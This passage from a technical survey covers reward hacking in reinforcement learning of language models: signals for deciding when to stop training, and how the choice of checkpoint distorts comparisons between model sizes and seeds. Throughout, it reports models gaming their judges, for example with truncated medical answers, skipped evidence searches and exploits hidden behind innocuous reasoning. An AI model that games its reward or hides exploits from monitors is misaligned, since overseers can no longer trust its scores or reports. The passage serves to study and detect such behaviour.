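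In each of the four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence, because two curves that both rise early in training will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times.

The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models. The two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked 75 steps early. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap gave a stopping regret of at most 0.13%, measured by the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by training reward. The score declined little in these runs, so it is still unclear how well the gap would work in a run with a severe decline.

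The signal needs a rubric and 3,000 responses per checkpoint, but no outside judge. The gap can show that a model is fooling the judge, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges who compared whole responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Counting outliers in a reward model

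*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* looks for exploitation in the vector, or list of numbers, that a reward model computes from each response and then uses to score it. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, is also trained to discard information unrelated to human preferences. Responses that exploit InfoRM tend to have vectors far from those of the starting model's responses.

To measure this, the researchers collect the vectors of many responses from the starting model and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the components vary together. For a new response with vector *s*, the squared distance from the mean is

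*d*² = (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ)

With a single component, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the starting model's vectors roughly follow a normal distribution, *d*² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least this large. The researchers flag a response when that probability is below 0.01. The signal is the share of flagged responses, which should be about 1% for the starting model because of this threshold.

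The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply as exploitation set in. The paper tests this with four language models and compares the flagged responses with GPT-4's judgments of which responses showed common forms of exploitation, such as repetition or excessive caution. Once the reward model is trained, the measure requires no labels and only one pass of each response through the reward model.

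This signal works only with InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers did not reliably match the exploiting responses, so a developer who already has a reward model, or who uses a language model as a judge, would have to train an InfoRM reward model. A model that learned a better way of answering might also produce outliers, so a rise in their share is a reason to read the flagged outputs before ending the run.

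### Reward on the questions the model finds hardest

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* selects a checkpoint using only the training logs. For each checkpoint, it measures the model's uncertainty on every question from the preceding 100 steps as the average negative log-probability per token of the model's eight answers. It then averages the rewards on the most uncertain few percent of questions and picks the checkpoint with the highest average. The rationale is that success on questions the model still finds hard is better evidence of its general ability than success on easy ones.

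The researchers tested this on three sets of mathematics problems. The method found the best checkpoint in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 comparisons for each set. Choosing by reward on a separate validation set did worse, and with one training set it never found the best checkpoint. This is some evidence against relying on a small validation set, though the comparison is noisy. One benchmark had only 50 problems, so the standard error is about seven percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

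All three models had a billion parameters or fewer. The share of questions to keep was chosen by accuracy on a benchmark that was also one of the four tests, which gave the method a small advantage. For the runs on one training set, this share was between 3% and 10%. Each training step covers eight questions, so the hardest 3% of a 100-step window is 24 questions. The paper reports that 10-step windows work nearly as well, but 3% of such a window would be only two or three questions.

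The method can't detect exploitation because its score is still the training reward. It might even make things worse, because a trick raises the reward most on questions the model can't solve honestly, and those are the questions the method counts. It is best kept for tasks where a program checks the answers and the check is hard to fool.

### Counting declines in a row

A developer with a trustworthy score still needs a rule for when to stop training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple one for computing clusters that many teams share. When the score is lower than the previous one at *k* evaluations in a row, the software ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the chips to another job. The default is *k* = 2.

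In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning jobs used to test the rule, true quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it rose to the end. With *k* = 2, 98% of the runs the rule stopped were declining. It stopped 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off stopped only 38% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

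These figures are probably optimistic, since the simulated declines had the shape that the rule is designed to detect. Results were also worse with noisier scores. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, about what a 100-question test gives, 91% of the stopped runs were declining. With a standard deviation of 0.12, 81% were, and the rule missed 30% of the declining runs.

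The right *k* depends on how often the developer evaluates. The default was one evaluation per 15% of the run, which leaves two or three evaluations after a typical peak. About 96 of the 200 simulated jobs were declining runs, and the rule stopped 93 jobs with *k* = 2, 57 with *k* = 3 and 2 with *k* = 4. With more frequent evaluations, the rule would be able to trigger before the run ended even with a larger *k*.

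A long plateau causes false alarms. If true quality is flat and the scores differ only by chance, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over ten evaluations on a plateau, a rule with *k* = 2 stops the run about 77% of the time, and one with *k* = 3 about 23% of the time. Stopping loses little if the plateau would have lasted, but some runs improve again later, and stopping them misses that improvement.

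The counter can also miss an obvious decline. Scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.37 never fall twice in a row, so *k* = 2 wouldn't stop the run. The older form of patience, which counts the evaluations since the best score, avoids this problem. EvalStop can detect exploitation only if exploitation lowers the score it monitors. If that score comes from the training judge, the counter will probably stay at zero while the model exploits the judge.

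### Exploits that a program can recognize

When the developer already knows the loophole and can write a program that detects its use, the share of outputs that exploit it can serve as a stopping signal. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of exploitation in coding tasks as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the reward. That is much too late to stop, but it allows comparisons between runs. Onset varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so a stopping step that was safe in one run may not be safe in the next.

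One simulator predicts the onset of reward exploitation before a run begins. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11%, compared with about 24% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. A developer could use such a forecast to decide how long to train and when to save checkpoints more often, provided that a detector exists and the new run draws on the same problems.

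The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of an exploit while it was still very rare. They trained a copy of a model to exploit coding tests, gave the original model the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and corrected for how unlikely the original was to write those words itself. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But the models were trained on examples, not by reinforcement learning, and the test mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models that weren't. The early estimates were also too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The method isn't ready to be used for deciding when to stop a run.

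| Signal | What it needs | Can it reveal exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | A few hundred reliable labels | Yes, if the labels measure true quality |
| Second judge | A judge with different errors from the first | Yes, except for tricks that fool both |
| Self-internalization gap | A rubric and about 3,000 responses per checkpoint | Designed for it, but can't reveal faults in the rubric |
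| Share of outliers | A specially trained reward model | Designed for it, but also flags harmless changes |
| Reward on uncertain questions | The training logs | No |
| Consecutive declines | Any evaluation score | Only if the score can |

### Using the same signal many times

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score is a mild form of optimization, like best-of-*n* sampling with checkpoints in place of responses. The chosen checkpoint tends to be good, but its score also tends to have been raised by chance variation in the validation set or by the second judge's errors. The score therefore slightly overestimates the checkpoint's quality.

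With eight checkpoints and one run, this matters little. It matters more if the developer repeatedly changes the reward, trains again and keeps each change that improves the second judge's score. After 20 rounds, the training recipe may be fitted to that judge's errors even though no model was trained on its scores. Adding the second judge to the reward has a stronger effect, because every update then pushes the model toward outputs that both judges overrate. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a detector of exploits to the reward can teach a model to hide its exploits from the detector.

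The usual protection is a final test that isn't used to make any choices. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared checkpoints on 150 development examples, chose the one from step 100, and then tested it on a separate set of 945. The balancing-robot paper tried every checkpoint on a benchmark and reported the chosen one throughout, so its benchmark score is probably slightly too high. Its trials on a real robot are separate evidence that the checkpoint works.

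One judge can give the reward, a second can choose the checkpoint, and a third, or preferably a group of people, can assess the result. If the final assessment is disappointing, the developer can't try the next checkpoint and report its result on the same test, because the test would then be part of the selection.

### From signal to procedure

Checkpoints need to be close enough together that one falls near the peak. If the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted peaks at step 400 and the developer saves every 100 steps, the nearest checkpoint is at most 50 steps away and keeps about 99% of the peak gain. Sudden changes, like those in the word puzzle that Biddulph and Carroll used, need closer spacing.

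Saving a checkpoint usually takes fewer resources than evaluating it. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a developer can save often, evaluate a few checkpoints across the run, and then evaluate more near the best one. Biddulph and Carroll went through the checkpoints in order, choosing the next one whose reward was at least 0.05 higher than that of the last one chosen, and always included the one with the highest reward. This suited their study of how exploitation changes during training. A stopping rule that chose checkpoints this way would skip most of a plateau in the reward, where true quality may already be falling, so even spacing is safer.

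A developer who wants to end a bad run early, and not just choose a checkpoint afterwards, has to evaluate during training. In the EvalStop simulations, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

Smoothing makes the training reward easier to read. *BuggyMLE* plots an eight-step moving average, which cuts independent noise to about a third. An average over past steps lags by about half the length of its window. This hardly matters with eight steps, but a 100-step average can still be rising when the reward has been falling for some time. For validation scores, adding questions is usually better than averaging across checkpoints, since each checkpoint is a different model.

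As a rule of thumb for patience, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping and going back to the last clean checkpoint if the reward keeps rising but the model's win rate against its starting version has not improved for 200 steps or more. Evaluating every 25 steps gives eight scores over that period, but evaluating every 100 steps gives only two, and two disappointing scores could easily be chance.

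With too little patience, a temporary dip can end the run. Extra patience wastes computing time but does little harm to quality, as long as the software keeps the best checkpoint so far. The developer should therefore be patient if there is enough computing time, and return to the saved best checkpoint instead of the one where the run stopped. The developer should write down the rule, including how to handle ties, before the run begins.

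Someone should read the chosen checkpoint's outputs before accepting it. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) gives examples of the problems this can reveal. The reward came partly from a model that checked medical answers for claims contradicted by the evidence. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer contradictions. After the researchers penalized very short answers, the trained model stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A small bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers got shorter again. In another setting, the trained model switched to Chinese. A few minutes of reading would have been enough to notice any of these problems, and the outputs needed to be read again after each fix.

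Reading 50 random outputs gives a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs, but only about a 40% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends reading the outputs with the highest rewards, which is a better way to find rare exploits. The reasoning a model writes before its answer isn't enough to identify exploits. At one early checkpoint in the EleutherAI experiment, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting, cheating or anything similar. If the chosen checkpoint exploits the reward, the developer can try an earlier one, but if every checkpoint does, the developer needs to fix the reward.

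### One run from start to finish

Suppose a language model learns to answer mathematics questions, and a judge passes or fails each answer. The training reward is the share of 512 answers that the judge passes. Every 100 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint and measures its accuracy on held-out questions with known answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Difference |
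|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 600 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 700 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The last checkpoint before the reward falls, at step 600, has an accuracy of 0.40. The final checkpoint has an accuracy of 0.20, so choosing the earlier one avoids the collapse. But accuracy peaked at 0.45 at step 400, 200 steps before the checkpoint that the reward rule selects. The rule's stopping regret is therefore 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the final checkpoint.

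The reward's fall from 0.75 to 0.74 is almost certainly noise. If the 512 answers are independent, the standard error of the reward at step 600 is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 512), or about 0.02. The drop of 0.16 between steps 700 and 800 is more than five times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance. In practice the answers aren't fully independent, because eight of them may respond to the same question. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors roughly double and the drop is about 2.6 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance.

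Correctly treating the dip at step 700 as noise makes the reward rule choose a worse checkpoint. A developer who does this will date the fall to step 800 and go back to step 700, where accuracy is only 0.35. The rule from Wu and colleagues selects the same checkpoint. It defines collapse as beginning when the reward drops below 80% of its peak, which is 0.60 here. If the reward first does so at step 800 and stays below that level, the last checkpoint before the collapse is from step 700. A three-point moving average of the reward also peaks at step 700.

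Held-out accuracy is a more useful signal. With a patience of *k* = 2, EvalStop ends the run at step 600, after accuracy has fallen to 0.44 and then 0.40, and returns the checkpoint from step 400. With *k* = 3, it ends the run 100 steps later, at step 700, and returns the same checkpoint.

With 500 held-out questions, the standard error is about 0.02, so the test can't show whether the true peak is at step 300, 400 or 500. The choice matters little, because steps 300 and 500 scored only one or two points below step 400. Testing all eight checkpoints takes 4,000 answers, about as many as eight training steps produce, or 1% of the run.

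The last column suggests that the checkpoint from step 400 also exploits the reward to some extent. The difference between reward and accuracy has roughly doubled since step 100, from 0.10 to 0.21. Some of this increase may be overfitting, since reward and accuracy are measured on different questions. The developer can check by having the training judge mark the held-out answers. If it accepts about 66% of them when only 45% are correct, at least a fifth of the answers are wrong but accepted, and those are the ones to read first.

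## How the stopping point changes comparisons between model sizes

A large model and a small one often reach their best true quality at different training steps. If both runs continue past those points, one model can look better at step 400 and the other at step 800. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models exploit their rewards more, partly because they compared checkpoints from different stages of training.

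### Why the peaks come at different steps

With the same batch size, every model trains on the same number of outputs per step, but some of those outputs don't affect the update. In GRPO, a group of attempts at a problem has no effect if all of them are right or all are wrong. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and a large model solves it in 20%. With eight attempts per group, the small model gets at least one right answer about 15% of the time and the large model about 83% of the time, so the large model learns from this problem more than five times as often. On an easy problem the advantage can reverse, because the large model may get all eight right and learn nothing. The same arithmetic applies to exploits, since training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it at least once.

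*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that, on math tasks, larger models learn more from the same number of samples and the same amount of compute, although the advantage grows more slowly as models get bigger. A larger model should therefore usually reach a given accuracy in fewer steps.

A larger model can move away from its starting point more slowly than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one had a lower KL distance at the same step. KL distance in those runs grew with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a large model whose KL distance was always 64% of a small model's would need 25% more steps to reach the same distance. If the small model's reward peaked at step 400, the large model would reach the same KL distance at step 500.

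Training settings also affect comparisons between model sizes. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best batch size, learning rate and model size all change with the amount of training compute, following power laws. A learning rate that suits one size may therefore be too high for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards varied outputs instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, higher learning rates consistently led to rapid overoptimization, so the researchers used only low ones. A 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the 1-billion-parameter model than the 2.8-billion-parameter one. If only two of these three sizes had been tested, the conclusion about size would have depended on which two.

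### Six ways to match two models

No method of pairing checkpoints from models of different sizes is neutral, because each holds one quantity equal and lets others vary.

| Matched by | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | The number of updates and, with equal batches, the number of outputs | Compute, and how far each model is from its peak |
| Same compute | Chip time or arithmetic operations | The number of updates |
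| Same KL distance | How far each model has moved from its own starting point | Starting quality, and what the model changed to get there |
| Same training reward | The average score | How much of the score the model deserved |
| Last checkpoint before a fall | Only the rule | Why each reward fell, and how far past its peak each model is |
| Held-out peak | Each model is at its best measured quality | Steps, compute, and everything that happens after the peak |

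Comparing model sizes at equal compute can mean comparing very different stages of training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 475 steps on 16 chips, which took about a day and a half. The 32-billion-parameter model took about four days on 32 chips to complete 400 steps. By these figures, each step of the larger model used about six times as much chip time, so the smaller run's total chip time would have been enough for only about 75 steps of the larger one.

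The result also depends on the size of the budget. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how a model's pass rate *R* grows with training compute *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the pass rate before training, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example with *B* = 1, a small model starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway after 1,000 chip-hours. A large model starts at 0.25, has a ceiling of 0.80 and gets halfway after 5,000. The small model leads by 0.40 to 0.34 after 1,000 chip-hours each, but the large one leads by 0.62 to 0.56 after 10,000. The curve never falls, so the formula describes a sound reward better than one that the model can exploit.

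KL distance seems a fairer measure of how much training has changed a model, but Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. It still gave consistent results within a single algorithm, at least for the two model sizes they tested.

Models of different sizes reach different KL distances under the same KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues, who trained models directly on preference pairs, found that a 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than larger models under the same settings and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. A developer who wants to compare models at the same KL distance therefore has to measure it at every checkpoint.

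### One pair of runs, several winners

The table shows two invented runs. Both use the same judge for the training reward and the same held-out questions for accuracy.

| Step | Small model: reward | Small model: accuracy | Large model: reward | Large model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 600 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
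| 800 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The large model leads by 12 points at step 400, but the small model leads by 19 at step 800. If a paper reported only the final checkpoints, readers would conclude that the small model learns this task much better.

The usual rule of taking the last checkpoint before the reward falls gives a third result. The small model's reward never falls, so the rule selects step 800, where accuracy is 0.49. The large model's reward falls after step 600, so the rule selects that step, where accuracy is 0.47. The small model scores two points higher, even though the large one had reached 0.58 earlier. The rule's stopping regret is 0.01 for the small model and 0.11 for the large one, so the result mostly reflects how far the rule falls short of each model's best checkpoint. With 500 held-out questions, a two-point difference is also well within the noise.

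When each model is stopped at its held-out peak, the large model scores higher, 0.58 to 0.50. This is the right comparison for a developer who has reliable labels and is choosing between the models.

Suppose that a step of the large model takes four times as much compute as a step of the small one. The large model at step 200 has then used as much compute as the small model at step 800, and its accuracy is higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.49. The table has no KL distances, but if the large model's KL distance grew more slowly, its checkpoint from step 600 might have the same distance as the small model's from step 400. Their accuracies are 0.47 and 0.46, so the two models would look about equally good.

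Matching models by training reward is ambiguous because the large model's reward rises and then falls, so it has the same reward at two very different checkpoints. It passes 0.60 before step 200 and returns to it at step 800, when its accuracy is 0.30. The small model has a reward of 0.60 at step 400, with an accuracy of 0.46. Using only the rising part of each curve avoids this ambiguity.

The choice of checkpoints also changes which model exploits its reward more. The difference between reward and accuracy is again a rough measure of exploitation, though it also includes any mistakes the judge made from the start.

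| Matched by | Difference, small model | Difference, large model | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 600 | 0.18 | 0.38 | The large model exploits far more |
| Reward of about 0.67, rising | 0.18 (step 600) | 0.14 (step 200) | The large model exploits slightly less |
| Last checkpoint before a fall | 0.23 (step 800) | 0.38 (step 600) | The large model exploits more |
| Held-out peak | 0.18 (step 600) | 0.20 (step 400) | The two are about the same |

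All four rows describe the same two runs. A paper that printed only one of them could support almost any claim about size.

### Experiments in which size made little difference

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both model sizes, although they had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training.

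They suggest that training against a reward may mostly reweight what a model already knows how to write. If so, a bigger model is a better starting point but puts no more pressure on the proxy. They acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model also moved more slowly, so at equal steps it would have been at an earlier stage of overoptimization. The result therefore holds at equal KL distance but might not at equal steps.

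Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using the same weak judge, prompts and settings. The exploitation rate, or the share of new credit that the stronger panel rejected, began near 39% for each size and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. All three sizes ended with similar scores from the weak judge, but the panel scored the larger models higher.

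The best checkpoint came at steps 250 and 200 for the two smaller models and at step 400 for the largest. Step 400 was the largest model's final checkpoint, so its real peak may have come later. Stopping regret was below 2% at every size, whether the checkpoint was chosen by the self-internalization gap or by training reward. The choice of signal probably would not have changed the ranking of the three models, but each size had only one run.

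### Experiments in which larger models did worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got a lower true reward, and with four of those five the drop was sudden.

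In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Most cars were already on the highway, so the average speed went up, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp never got through.

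Larger networks did no harm when the proxy and the true reward depended on the same skill. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the player for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints in the game. Pan and colleagues also found that training for longer could have the same effect as using a larger network. With another proxy in the same game, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. Two model sizes may therefore differ partly because one is further along this rise and fall.

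These networks learned everything from scratch in a simulator, so a small one might lack the capacity to find the trick. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge, and even a fairly small one can already pad an answer or flatter a judge. Tricks that require more skill could still appear suddenly at a certain model size, but the traffic result doesn't help much in predicting that size.

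More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online direct preference optimization to train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Each model wrote two stories per prompt, a judge model with 4 billion parameters chose between them, and the update favored the chosen one. To estimate true quality, the researchers had a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, compare stories in pairs, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings like those in chess.

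With the version of the training judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest held-out rating of any size, but it peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and the two smaller models peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run. A comparison at the final step would have measured the largest model more than 300 steps past its peak.

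With the other version of the judge, which gave only a verdict, larger models got higher ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at step 450. The model sizes and the judge's parameter count were the same in both cases, so size alone does not explain the early peak. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say the rating curves don't establish why the decline happened.

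Choosing a judge from a pilot run with a small model could lead to the wrong choice for a larger one. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, training with the reasoning judge gave a peak rating 35 points higher than training with the verdict-only judge, a difference small enough to be chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the verdict-only judge gave a peak about 300 points higher. However, the judge that produced these ratings also gives only a verdict, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only training judge. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from their 4-billion-parameter models, it chose the story from the model trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, which is no clear preference.

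### Experiments in which smaller models did worse

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. A much larger model judged that 42.6% of outputs exploited this reward when the trained model had 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Adding a check against reference answers lowered the share at every size, to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

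Even at 32 billion parameters, the model trained with the crude reward gave a worse response than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases.

The trend with model size also depended on the algorithm and the measure. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With DAPO, the share of exploiting outputs fell from 67.2% to 45.5% between 2 and 8 billion parameters. With GRPO it stayed between 48% and 53%, and with RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67% to 68%. On harmless questions, RLOO did more damage to the larger model, making 86.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses worse, compared with 79.5% of the smallest model's.

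*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents. Less capable models scored higher on its measure of exploitation, even though all the models had nearly the same score on the validation tests, which served as the proxy. The comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show how exploitation developed during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models were more prone to overoptimization. The link between a response's length and how much training had raised its probability was strongest in the smallest model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length.

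The rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much a comparison between model sizes depends on the measure. They trained models of three sizes without their proposed remedy and compared them all over steps 400 to 600, because comparing them at the end of runs of different lengths would mix up the effects of exploitation and training time. The average training reward in that window was between 93% and 98% for every size, so the models were nearly matched on reward as well as on steps. The table uses the stronger judge's scores, and the last column shows how far the training judge's scores exceeded them.

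| Subject and model size | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 | Drop | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 46.9 |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 40.3 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 48.1 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 37.2 |

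Larger models exploit less in both subjects when exploitation is measured by the gap. The drop from the peak score shows no steady trend with size, and the 4-billion-parameter model does worst on this measure in both subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model lost the smallest share of its peak score, about 10% in medicine and 25% in science. These are single runs, so the differences between neighboring sizes could easily be chance.

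### How the measure can create a size effect

The gap between two judges can shrink as models get larger, even if no model has learned to exploit either one. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. A small model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.58, which is 0.28 above its accuracy. A large model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.76, only 0.16 above its accuracy, because it produces fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. This could explain part of the trend in the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, and possibly part of the trend that Yao and colleagues found, since their measure also covers all outputs.

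There are two ways around this. One is to measure the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is 40% for both models in the example, and see whether it rises during training. The other is to look only at what changed. Mahmoud and colleagues counted newly credited criteria, and Yao and colleagues also report the rate of exploitation among outputs that scored higher than the model's earlier ones. The choice of measure may help explain why model size had little effect on new credit, while larger models did better on the measures of overall error.

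Policies with the same proxy reward can exploit it to different degrees. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

The effect of model size probably also depends on the type of exploit. A model of any size can earn false credit by meeting half of a two-part criterion, as often happened in the medical runs, but stopping a car on a ramp to raise average speed took a larger network. Size should therefore matter mainly for exploits that only some models can find. None of these experiments tests this directly, which could be done by training models of several sizes on a reward that contains both an easy exploit and a hard one.

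### What a claim about size has to hold fixed

Comparing reward exploitation across model sizes requires the same prompts, judge, scoring rules, output limit, held-out questions and algorithm for every size. The algorithm matters because the trend changed so much between DAPO and RLOO. The learning rate is harder to control, because a shared value may suit one size better, while separate values make training steps less comparable across models. The safest option is to run the comparison with both shared and separate learning rates and check whether the conclusion holds.

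A claim that one model exploits the reward more than another also needs a definition of "more". Exploitation after the same number of steps matters to a developer with a fixed training schedule. Exploitation at the same reward matters to someone who monitors only the reward and wants to know how far to trust it. For a developer who can't measure true quality, what matters most is how much quality a model loses if training continues too long. These three comparisons can give different answers for the same pair of models, as the invented runs show.

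Stopping each model early is a reasonable way to find out which is more useful, but a poor way to find out which exploits its reward more, because it leaves out the part of training where the models differ most. At their held-out peaks, the two invented models had almost the same difference between reward and accuracy, 0.18 and 0.20. Stopping before the training reward falls is even worse for comparing exploitation, because each model stops at a different distance past its peak and the reader can't tell how far.

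To compare exploitation, a researcher should therefore keep training after both peaks, save checkpoints at the same intervals for every model size, and publish the full curves of reward and true quality. The intervals have to be short enough to save a checkpoint close to the earliest peak. Raychev and colleagues rated their models every 10 steps but saved weights only every 50. Their largest model peaked near step 130, so the closest saved checkpoint would have been from step 150.

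## How the stopping point changes comparisons between seeds and methods

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can also peak at different steps, and one may collapse while the other keeps improving. Researchers run several seeds to measure how much the result varies by chance. Picking a separate checkpoint for each run can hide that variation.

### How repeats of one experiment come apart

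A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training questions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model from scratch, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied GRPO to them on grade-school mathematics problems. For a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens of text, they plot two seeds with nearly identical training reward. Midway through GRPO training, the two runs' rewards on held-out problems diverged, and the worse run reached only 10%.

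Bansal and colleagues attribute the 10% to the reward of 0.1 given for a correctly formatted but wrong answer. The worse model had learned to format its answers but could solve almost no new problems. Training made ten passes over the same problems, so the model may have memorized answers, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. A rule based only on the training reward would treat the two runs alike. The problem disappeared with checkpoints trained on at least 10 billion tokens.

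Repeated runs can also differ widely when no language model is involved. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, agents land a simulated spacecraft by planning with a "world model", which learns from recorded flights to predict what the craft will do next. The researchers trained eight world models with identical code and different seeds. In five of the eight runs, landing performance collapsed while the validation loss kept improving. Eight runs are few, so this result is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

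Training again with the same seed didn't always give the same result. With one seed, training collapsed on one type of graphics card, where the last ten checkpoints averaged −32 points per flight, but not on another, where they averaged +158. Rounding differences between the chips may be responsible, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that a measure of the world model's internal structure could predict the collapse. That claim was based on a single run, in which the measure had a correlation of −0.71 with landing performance. In other runs, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79. The researchers then screened 108 other statistics. The best one had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but on 12 new runs its correlation was close to zero. A stopping signal that worked in one run, or was found by searching through many candidates, therefore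 needs a test on new runs. The self-internalization gap also needs one, since Mahmoud and colleagues had only one seed in each setting.

### The best of many checkpoints looks better than it is

A checkpoint chosen for its high score usually owes part of that score to chance errors in the test. If all the checkpoints are equally good, the expected excess over true quality is

excess = *m*ₙ × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

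Here *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints. The table assumes that ρ = 0 and that the standard error is 2 percentage points, which is about what a 600-question test gives when accuracy is near 50%.

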